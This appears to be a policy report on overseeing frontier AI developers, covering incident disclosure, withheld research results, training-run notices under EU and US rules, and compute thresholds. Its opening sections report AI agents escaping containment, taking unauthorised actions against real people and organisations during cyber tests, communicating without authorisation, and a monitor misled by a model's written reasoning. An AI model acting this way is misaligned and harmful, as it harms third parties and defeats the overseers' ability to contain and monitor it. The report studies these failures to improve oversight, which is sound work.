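| Claude Opus 4.7 | probably April | 24 July | no date given | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | between April and July | 24 July | no date given | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's internal research model | June | 24 July | no date given | 30 July | Anthropic, Casar |
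| GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model | 9 to 13 July | by 20 July | FBI knew before OpenAI | 21 July | Mehraj and Jayaprakash, OpenAI, Anthropic |

The public learned of the first three incidents only six days after Anthropic found them. But the earliest of them had gone unnoticed for about three months, and the Opus 4.6 incident for about seven months. Even a strict reporting deadline, such as California's 15 days, can't make a company report an incident it hasn't found. Casar argued that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic did find them itself, but it started searching only because a rival had disclosed a similar failure.

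Anthropic's first account was also wrong about the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The July claim was based on the models' written reasoning, and Anthropic said that analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly. An authority that received the July account would therefore have had the wrong number of incidents and the wrong explanation for almost six weeks. Reporting quickly is still better than waiting, but companies need to follow up on their first reports.

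The known incidents may be only some of those that happened. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that its experimental agents had escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). The state claims that OpenAI disclosed only 28 of these incidents (Focal News, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies*). It also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escapes in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. California still has to prove all this in court, but OpenAI has conceded part of the last allegation.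 According to Casar, its technical report acknowledged that an internal team saw the models communicating without authorisation in late May and that no one escalated it.

### How far vetting and testing reduce the risk

Regulators have good reasons to treat internal use differently from release. Millions of strangers can use a public model, and some will try to misuse it, whereas an internal model's users are employees whom the company can vet, monitor and dismiss. The company also needs to test models without their safeguards to learn how dangerous they are and what protection they need. Rules that made such testing as burdensome as a release might leave everyone knowing less about those dangers.

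The damage in Anthropic's incidents was also limited. The company believes all 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's software belonged to security firms that install new software to check it. Each run involved one copy of a model working on its assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what the models had done. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack.

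Both companies also responded without being legally required to. Anthropic paused its cyber tests and built a monitor that blocks escape attempts in real time. OpenAI paused some training, and on 7 August it put Astra under tighter restrictions and warned the public about the model's possible cyber abilities.

Vetting works well against misuse by insiders, but not completely, because a vetted employee can still turn dishonest or come under pressure. It helps less against theft, since outside hackers don't go through vetting. It does nothing to stop a model from misbehaving while an honest employee is using it. There are also more users than there seem to be, because one researcher may run several agents at once, and those agents can start others. Stix and colleagues worry about power, but the people who might abuse it are the company's own leaders, who also control the vetting.

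Testing has a different weakness, in that it finds only the dangers a company thinks to look for. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of behaviour this serious. The company had never run a cyber exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and could not be solved within its limits. When it later built such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, still did so about 30% of the time. One of the company's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing was real.

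Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent, whether a company or a government runs the test. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during a test in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. A law that required more testing before release, but set no standards for containing the models, would mean more of the activity that led to these incidents.

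Voluntary restrictions on one model can make that model safer to develop without slowing the company's research much. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, the computing power it devoted to training and experiments with models of that class fell by 59.2%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed. A regulator monitoring only Astra would have missed this shift.

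## Research results that companies hold back

A regulator with full access to every unreleased model would still miss some of what AI companies know. A company may use a model to discover something about the outside world, find a better way to train models, or measure that its own progress has sped up. Such results can change what a regulator should prepare for, but rules about models may never cover them. Two disclosures in late 2026, one about cryptography and one about training, made results of this kind public.

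### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers made the discoveries separately, "in recent months", while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and are not an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers, because those use different mathematics.

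The companies told the US government first ("promptly", they say) and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) then heard from its American partner through classified channels, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The public was informed last, and piecemeal.

| Date | Who learned | What they learned |
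|---|---|---|
| "recent months" | researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI | the weaknesses |
| "promptly" afterwards | US government | the companies' reports |
| by 3 December | NCSC | that the discovery was new and valid |
| 2 December | the public | AI companies had found something that affects cryptography in use |
| 3 December | the public | the discovery had nothing to do with a paper Anthropic had just published |
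| 5 December | the public | which companies were involved, and that they had been testing unreleased models |

The companies have not named the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They have an obvious reason to keep the methods secret, since an attacker could use them. They are also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to prevent anyone from using the models to develop similar attacks. The companies gave no separate reason for withholding the dates, which would be of little use to an attacker but would show how long the companies and the US government had known. Without the dates, outsiders cannot calculate how far the regulator or the public lagged behind.

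Saying so little caused some confusion. On 30 November Anthropic had published research on a theoretical quantum attack against the next generation of cryptography, and many readers could not tell whether the American warning two days later referred to it. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had to explain that it did not. The US government also issued two statements on 2 December that seemed to conflict. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American secrets and breaks foreign codes, wrote of "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while a joint statement by the NSA and two other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile them, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both could be true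 if only a few governments can exploit the weaknesses. Whitehouse's comments suggest this, since he did not expect criminals to manage it.

Organisations can protect themselves without knowing the details of the discovery by moving to the post-quantum standards sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. The NCSC, which also knows something about the discovery, has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the country's highest-priority systems. The different dates don't necessarily mean that they disagree about the danger, since two companies can move more easily than a country can.

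Anthropic had been more open about an earlier discovery. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The other improved on known attacks against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk.

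In both cases the decision was left to the company, which chose sensibly. The December case is about the best that can be expected of a voluntary arrangement. The American authorities apparently heard quickly and had experts who could understand the information. Britain heard only because the US government chose to tell it, and the joint statement mentions no other government.

### A change in the pace of training

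The second disclosure concerned OpenAI's own progress. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen before. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". You give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". You do the same for every token in the test text, take the natural logarithm of each probability, average the results and reverse the sign:

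loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

A perfect predictor would score 0. Researchers also call this number *log-perplexity*, because *perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's scores for the first time. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that. The scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model assigned to the correct next token rose from about 37% to over 45%.

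The more important finding was that pretraining loss began falling faster in February 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, plotted the scores of OpenAI's models by release date and fitted two straight lines. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

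The public learned of this change about nine months after it began. At the new rate, loss falls by about 0.117 in nine months, a drop that would have taken more than five years at the old rate. OpenAI must have known of the change earlier than the chart suggests, because it could measure each model's loss well before releasing it.

Outsiders who had been using some of these models could tell that they were good but not why, because customers get a model only after post-training and OpenAI measured loss on private text from its own code. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that this loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. From GPT-5.3 on, pretraining was improving again. A regulator trying to predict the next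 year's models would have wanted to know about this second source of progress.

How much was hidden is open to dispute. Commenting in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that public information largely explains the jump. People who follow the industry knew that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and Greg Brockman had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then used computing power it had previously been unable to use well. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, gives this view some support. Its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5 in 2026, so part of the recent fall in loss only returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached.

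If gw is right, the fast rate may not last. But outsiders could at most have guessed at the change from such hints, and could not have known its size. It also matters a great deal to a regulator whether the change was a one-off catch-up or a lasting acceleration, and OpenAI's internal data would help to distinguish the two.

The measurement has weaknesses. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test text is small. The scores also may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, which came with GPT-4o. The newer method has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to put more text into each token, which makes each token harder to predict. Without a correction, that would hide some of the earlier progress and exaggerate the sevenfold ratio. The change came long before February, so it would not explain the steep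 fall since then.

Anthropic responded on 4 December by publishing its own loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that AI labs rarely share this kind of data. The labs certainly have it. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that companies measure the progress of their training methods every few months, and he wants them to publish more of their results.

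Better training methods are even harder to see from outside. If a new method lets a company train a stronger model with the same computing power, a notice based on computing power will look the same as the last one. When Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment of its research, METR still had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether the conclusions depended on the missing material. METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

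### No general duty to report results

No current law appears to require an AI company to report a research result as such to an authority. The main AI laws in California, New York and the EU impose duties concerning models, incidents and risks. A result might come up in a report the company already has to write, for example if it bears on the risks of a particular model. But a company that found a weakness in widely used cryptography, or saw its training progress speed up sevenfold, would not have to report it for that reason alone.

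The agreement that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026 does not fill this gap. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

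### Who hears first in computer security and biology

Other fields have had to decide who should hear about a dangerous finding. In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program normally tells its maker first, because the maker can fix it. Under this practice, called *coordinated disclosure*, the two sides keep the flaw secret while the maker prepares a fix, and then publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives makers 90 days and then publishes even if there is no fix, so that makers cannot delay publication indefinitely. If a flaw affects many products, an organisation such as the CERT Coordination Center can contact all the makers.

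A weakness in the mathematics of encryption fits this model only partly. Millions of products may use the same algorithm, which has to be replaced because an update can't repair it. Replacement takes years, so a 90-day deadline would expose almost everyone. It therefore made sense for the companies to go to a government, which can press whole industries to switch.

Biology relies more on review before the work is done. A 2014 US policy, since replaced, required institutions that received federal money for life-science research to review any work with any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins. If the work could have one of seven listed effects, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, the institution had 30 days to notify the federal agency funding it. The institution then had to agree with the agency on a plan to reduce the risk, which could include limits on what the researchers published.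 Institutions notified the funder first because it could change the experiment or stop paying for it.

Early review matters because a finished result is hard to contain. In 2011 two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets through the air. By the time a US advisory board got involved, the experiments were over and the journals' reviewers had read the papers. The board first recommended that the journals leave out key details, then changed its mind, and both papers came out in 2012.

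AI companies cannot always use this approach, because they often don't know in advance what a model will discover. But before testing a model's ability to break encryption, they could agree on whom to call if it succeeds.

The loss record fits neither model, because nobody can patch a faster rate of progress and the scores would not help anyone build a weapon. The main reason to keep the scores secret is commercial, which justifies withholding them from competitors but not from a regulator that can protect confidential information.

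### Whether a reporting duty could work

One objection is that a duty to report "significant research results" would be too vague. Companies run so many experiments that a cautious one might send the authority thousands of reports, while a secretive one could decide that none of its results were significant. The importance of a training method may also be unclear at first. Davidson gives an example with invented numbers, in which a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 FLOP (arithmetic operations) but four times as efficient at 10^25. A company that tested it only on a small scale could honestly think it was minor.

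This argument works well against a general duty, but much less well against a short list of specific triggers. Biology's list of 15 agents and seven effects was one such list. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has an even narrower trigger, since it requires manufacturers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in their product. An AI law could similarly require companies to report serious weaknesses they find in widely used cryptographic algorithms. That would have covered the December discoveries but not the July ones.

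For progress in training, a company could be required to report whenever its loss fell as much within three months as it used to fall in a year. On METR's fitted lines, OpenAI's loss fell that much in about seven weeks after the break, so the authority would have been told by the spring of 2026 instead of in November. Real scores jump from model to model, and GPT-4.5 would probably have triggered a report a year earlier. A false alarm like that would do little harm if the report is short and confidential.

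However, loss alone would miss much of what models gain in post-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149. Most of that gap came from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good outputs. A company could also make its loss look flat by changing the test text. The rule would need a second measure taken after post-training, and a requirement to rescore older models whenever the test changes.

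The other objection to reporting is that every additional person who knows about a weakness could leak or misuse it. A first report can leave out the method and state only what the weakness affects, how serious it is and who knows about it, but an authority will need more than that to check the claim. The easiest evidence to check can also be the most dangerous to hand over. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, the HAWK attack is extremely easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is harder to verify, and even a computer-checked proof may need human experts to confirm that it proves the right statement.

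Intelligence agencies have secure channels and cryptographers, and the December case suggests that they can handle such a report without revealing the algorithm. A civilian AI regulator may have neither, so a law would probably have to make companies report different results to different authorities. But an agency that breaks codes may prefer to keep a weakness secret and use it. The US government already has an internal process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws or keep them for intelligence work. The NSA chose to warn people this time, but a reporting law should not depend on the agency making that choice again. The law could require the authority to tell the public, by a fixed date, at least that it has received a report and what precautions to take.

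## Notifying the government of large training runs

A reporting duty is much easier to write for a large training run than for a significant research result. A company knows about the run well in advance because it has to reserve thousands of chips for weeks. It can also state the run's size as one number, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) its chips perform.

In a *training-run notice*, a company tells an authority that it is planning, is carrying out, or has finished a training run above a set size. A law requiring these notices must specify the size threshold, a method for estimating FLOP, the reporting deadline, the authority that receives the report, and what the report must contain. The United States began building such a system in 2023 and abandoned it in 2025. The European Union has required notices since August 2025.

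### Estimating the size of a run

For many language models, developers can use a simple approximation:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*P* is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training run. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

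Suppose a company trains a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The run needs 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the company's chips together perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second, training takes 3 million seconds, or about 35 days. The run passes 10^25 FLOP on day 3 and 10^26 on day 29.

The company can also work from its hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula:

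training FLOP = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* is the number of seconds they run, *H* is each chip's peak speed, and *U* is the share of that peak they reach. About 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each running at 40% of its peak of roughly 10^15 operations per second, would complete the example run in the same 35 days.

Neither method is exact. The first formula assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token, but many recent models use only a fraction of them. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the run would need about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission accepts estimates that the company believes are accurate to within 30%, so a company could honestly estimate this smaller run at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and conclude that it fell below a threshold of 10^25. The original run is twelve times the threshold, so an error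 of that size would not bring it below.

Many frontier runs probably last longer than 35 days. Epoch AI found that training times for the largest language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also estimated that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a company that started later could use better chips and methods. A notice at the start of a run gives the authority more warning if the run is longer.

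### The American attempt

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to start collecting information within 90 days from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful general-purpose models (archived by AGORA as *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, 2023). The companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the model weights, and how they protected both. They also had to report the results of tests for dangerous abilities, including helping with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and self-replicating.

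Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP, a thousand times lower, presumably because even a small specialised model could be dangerous in biology. The example run would pass 10^23 FLOP in 42 minutes.

The order also required anyone who acquired or built a large enough computing cluster to report its location and computing power. The threshold was a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, and the connections between machines also had to be fast enough. The cluster in the example has almost exactly that peak speed.

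Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent system, which the Federal Register (2024) published for comment. Companies would have emailed a notice to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security each year on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Each notice would have covered activity in the past quarter and any run above 10^26 FLOP planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions on the same subjects as the executive order, and companies would have had 30 days to answer. After reporting a run, a company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters in a row.

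The proposal would have affected very few companies. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded the thresholds, and that almost no model then in use had taken 10^26 FLOP to train. It expected the new respondents to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. That is a trivial amount of work for companies that spend very large sums on a single training run.

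President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before Commerce finalized the rule. Ansari (2026) says in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the order still showed that governments can administer reporting based on computing power. This seems generous, because the government ran only one survey and the regular notices never began, so nobody learned whether companies would have reported accurately or on time.

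### The European notice

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 52 requires the company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of the company learning that it will.

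The second trigger is the important one. The Commission's non-binding guidelines on how it will apply the law tell companies to estimate a model's total training compute before they start the large pretraining run. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two weeks begin then. If it is below, the company has to track its compute use throughout the model's life and notify the Commission if the total is going to pass the threshold.

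The Commission counts the computing power used for pretraining, later training and generating private training data, including data the company discards. If a company generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a trillion-parameter model that generated 5 trillion tokens of training data would use 10^25 FLOP on that alone. Safety tests, failed experiments and research that only adds to the staff's knowledge do not count.

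The notice can be very short. It must give the estimated FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the company calculated it.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 52* marks no change to the duty to notify. That duty began on 2 August 2025, and companies that were already training or planning such a model for later sale then had two weeks to report it. The Commission had no power to punish anyone for the first year, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Companies that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply for that model.

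There appears to be no public count of the notices the Commission has received. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to protection for trade secrets. Even a complete list need not include the date each notice arrived, which is needed to judge whether the rule gives early warning.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. Mätzler writes that the office expected companies to have already checked whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk, and that it asked extra questions of those whose models did. The office is following up on the duty to notify, but its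 requests came more than a year after that duty began.

### When each rule would apply to the example run

Suppose the example run starts on 20 April and ends on 24 May, and the company intends to sell the model in Europe. The table applies all three rules to this run, as if the American ones were in force.

| Rule | Threshold | Run passes it | Notice due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | 10^25 FLOP | day 3 (22 April) | two weeks after the company knows it will pass; 3 May if it settled the plan on 19 April | in force |
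| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | day 29 (18 May) | no fixed date ("on an ongoing basis") | revoked January 2025 |
| Proposed Commerce rule | 10^26 FLOP | day 29 (18 May) | 15 April if the company had planned the run by then, otherwise 15 July | never final |

In practice, a company reserves chips for a run of this size well before training starts. If it settled the plan on 1 April, the European notice would be due on 15 April, five days before training began. The deadline could fall much later only if the company had seriously underestimated the run's size. Even if it noticed only when the run passed 10^25 operations on 22 April, it would have to report by 6 May, with more than two weeks of training left.

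The Commerce rule could have given much earlier or much later warning, depending on when the company decided on the run. If the company had planned it by mid-January, it would have had to report the run on 15 January, 95 days before training started. If it had decided on 16 April, its next notice would have been due on 15 July, 52 days after training ended. The 2023 study *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* raised a similar problem with periodic inspections of data centres, which could miss a run short enough to fit between two visits. The Commerce rule's six-month look-ahead would have solved this problem for most frontier runs, since they take a lot of planning. The EU solves it for all frontier runs by requiring notice within a fixed time of the decision.

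### What a notice tells the authority

A notice offers a way out of the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, because the authority learns from it that a particular company is about to train a particular model. New York's registration duty provides less information, since it identifies the developers but not their internal systems.

The authority can use the time to prepare. Britain's AI Security Institute has had only days to test some models before release. With notice at the start of pretraining, the institute could have begun getting testers and secure computers ready long before the models arrived, though the notice would not have given it longer access.

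A notice contains almost nothing about capability. When a company sends one before or early in training, it doesn't know what the finished model will be able to do, so the regulator's lag hasn't begun. To shorten the lag, the regulator has to ask again once the company has test results. It could time this request if it knew when training would end, but the Commission does not ask for that date in its guidelines. A company may reveal the date anyway when it describes how it estimated FLOP from its hardware, because that method requires working out how long its chips will run. It has no need to mention time if it instead uses the formula based on parameters and tokens.

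The Commission learns much more from a company that disputes its model's classification than from one that accepts it. A company can argue that its model passes 10^25 FLOP but doesn't match the most advanced models. The Commission expects it to support this claim with actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises it to describe the model's architecture, size, data and training techniques. A company that accepts the classification can send little more than a number. Companies have no hope of winning this argument for the models a regulator most needs to know about, so their notices for those models will be the least informative. The Commission could fix this by asking every company for its benchmark forecasts.

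The guidelines also treat a model as the same model however the company develops it after the large pretraining run. This sensibly stops a company from escaping its duties by renaming a model, but it also lets one notice cover years of development. A company could add months of reinforcement learning and make the model far better at hacking without having to send a second notice under Article 52. The AI Act separately requires the company to keep assessing and reducing the model's risks.

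The American proposal was better on content, since its follow-up questions covered security and the results of dangerous-capability tests, but the European rule is better on timing. A combined rule would require an early notice with an expected end date, followed by test results soon after the company has them. Neither rule was designed to inform the public. Commerce would have kept the answers confidential, and in Europe the public would see at most the list of systemic-risk models.

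### The dispute over compute thresholds

All these rules depend on regulators being able to learn something useful about a model from the amount of computing power used to train it. Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that thresholds based on training compute are shortsighted. According to the summary of her argument in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, more compute does not always mean more risk, and thresholds do not account for what developers can do to improve a model's answers after training.

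Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended a limited use of compute thresholds the same year. They agreed that compute is an imperfect measure, but noted that it tends to rise with capability and that a company can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. They proposed using it as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. What the company must do about those models would then depend on other evidence.

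The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Hooker's objections seriously weaken the case for a law that treats FLOP as a measure of danger, but they matter less if FLOP is only a first filter. Such a filter can tolerate many false alarms if the closer look takes little effort, and a European notice places almost no burden on a company. The filter fails if it misses dangerous models, so the question is whether developments since 2024 have made that more likely.

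Later training has become much more important, as the gap in capability between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 showed. The EU includes such training in its total, but it can be too small a part of the total to notice. Suppose the company in the example uses another 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning. This adds less than 1%, and the total still rounds to 1.2 × 10^26.

Counting later training separately would make it visible. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set compute thresholds. One of the four would prohibit post-training above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the 10^24 in the example. The four would ban training above totals that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, which shows how little agreement there is about where danger begins.

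Developers can also get more out of a model by using more computing power when it answers, either letting it reason for longer or having it try a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Ansari suggests that a capability which would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model uses enough computing power when answering. The numbers are illustrative, but a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would trigger neither the European rule nor the American ones, all of which ignore computing power at the time of use. This matters especially for internal use, because a company with its own chips can spend far more on an important research question than most customers would pay for an answer.

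Better training methods steadily reduce what a threshold catches. Epoch AI estimates that they make training about three times as efficient each year, with a plausible range from two to six. At the central rate, a company could match the example model with less than 10^26 FLOP after two months, and with less than 10^25 after about 27 months. By then the frontier would have moved on, so the authority would probably know what models of that strength can do, but not who was training them. If such a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, it would be dangerous even two years behind the frontier. Better methods may also explain part of the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which no FLOP figure would have shown.

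A company can exploit some of these effects. Ansari lists four ways to keep training below a threshold that were identified by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and running a model with unusually large amounts of computing power. The European counting rules don't address the fourth, but they cover much of the first three because a company that builds on existing weights has to include the computing power used to train them.

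They also leave a gap for *distillation*, in which a company trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The computing power used to train the larger model does not count towards the small one's total. If the larger model is on sale in Europe, the Commission should already have a notice about it. If the company keeps the larger model in-house, a notice is less clearly required, because the duty applies to "providers", which the AI Act defines as companies that place a model on the market.

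The threshold is also becoming less effective at singling out the most advanced models. The computing power used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari, so more and more unremarkable models will pass 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues, who wrote a detailed defence of the EU's approach, recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly. At that rate of growth, a tenfold increase would keep the threshold selective for only about 20 months, so the regular review matters more than the increase. The Commission can adjust the threshold or add other measures without a new law. Its research arm published six reports on classifying models in October 2025, including work on compute thresholds, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

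Under the AI Act, companies can argue that a model above the threshold isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below it as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Such a designation requires the Commission or the panel to know enough about the model, which is unlikely before release.

For notices, the low European threshold is still the better choice. Frontier developers' largest training runs probably exceed it by a wide margin, so it should cover them for years, and a few unnecessary notices do little harm. A higher threshold would make more sense for the expensive duties that follow a notice. The threshold's main weakness is that it misses capability gains made without another large pretraining run.

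### Checking notices against chip and power records

All these systems rely on the company's own figures. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK had no independent technical way to check whether a company had reported its training compute accurately or reported every relevant run.

If a company rents its chips, the cloud provider's billing records could confirm much of a notice. Providers already record which chips a customer used and for how long. For the example run, the records would show about 83 million chip-hours on H100s. At peak speed, that is enough for 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which sets an upper limit. The records would not show exactly how efficiently the chips ran. If the authority assumed 30% to 50% of peak speed, it would estimate 0.9 to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is consistent with the company's figure of 1.2 × 10^26. The authority could use this estimate to catch a company that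 reported a tenth of the true amount, but not to determine whether a run had just passed 10^26 FLOP.

Unreported runs are harder to find. Egan and Heim proposed that cloud providers add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a threshold, which wouldn't require looking at the customer's data or code. Executive Order 14110 similarly directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report large training runs by foreign customers, which would have given the government a source other than the developer. But a customer can divide its work among several providers, and a company that owns its data centres has no cloud provider to report it.

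Electricity use reveals a large data centre whoever owns it. The 100,000 chips in the example would draw about 70 megawatts, excluding cooling and other equipment. But power use alone doesn't show whether chips are being used to train AI, simulate the climate or answer customers' questions. Software that combines power use with network traffic and other signals can do better. In one test it recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The test assumed that nobody was trying to hide anything. Ansari found no systematic tests against companies that disguise their workloads, and no published false-alarm rate for power monitoring alone.

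Chips would be the most direct source of information about large training runs. H100s already contain counters that track the operations they perform, but Nvidia designed these to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. By one estimate, secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and it would take another four years before enough chips had them. If chipmakers started now, the meters would not be widespread before the middle of 2032.

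A register of large clusters, like the one that Executive Order 14110 required, would be useful much sooner. The authority could use it to see that a company owns a cluster able to pass 10^25 FLOP in three days. If that company had sent no notices for a year, the authority would have good reason to ask what it had used the cluster for.

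## Reports on internal use under California and New York law

A company usually sends a training-run notice before it knows what the model can do. California and New York require the largest frontier developers to report later, when they are using their models. These regular *internal-use reports* go to a government office and summarise the dangers of a developer's use of its own models. California's requirement took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

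### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, even if it never releases one. This avoids the difficulty in the European notice, which depends on a company placing a model on the market.

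The duties on internal use apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. This test spares small companies, but it would also exempt a start-up that raised billions of dollars from investors, trained a frontier model and used it only in-house, selling nothing.

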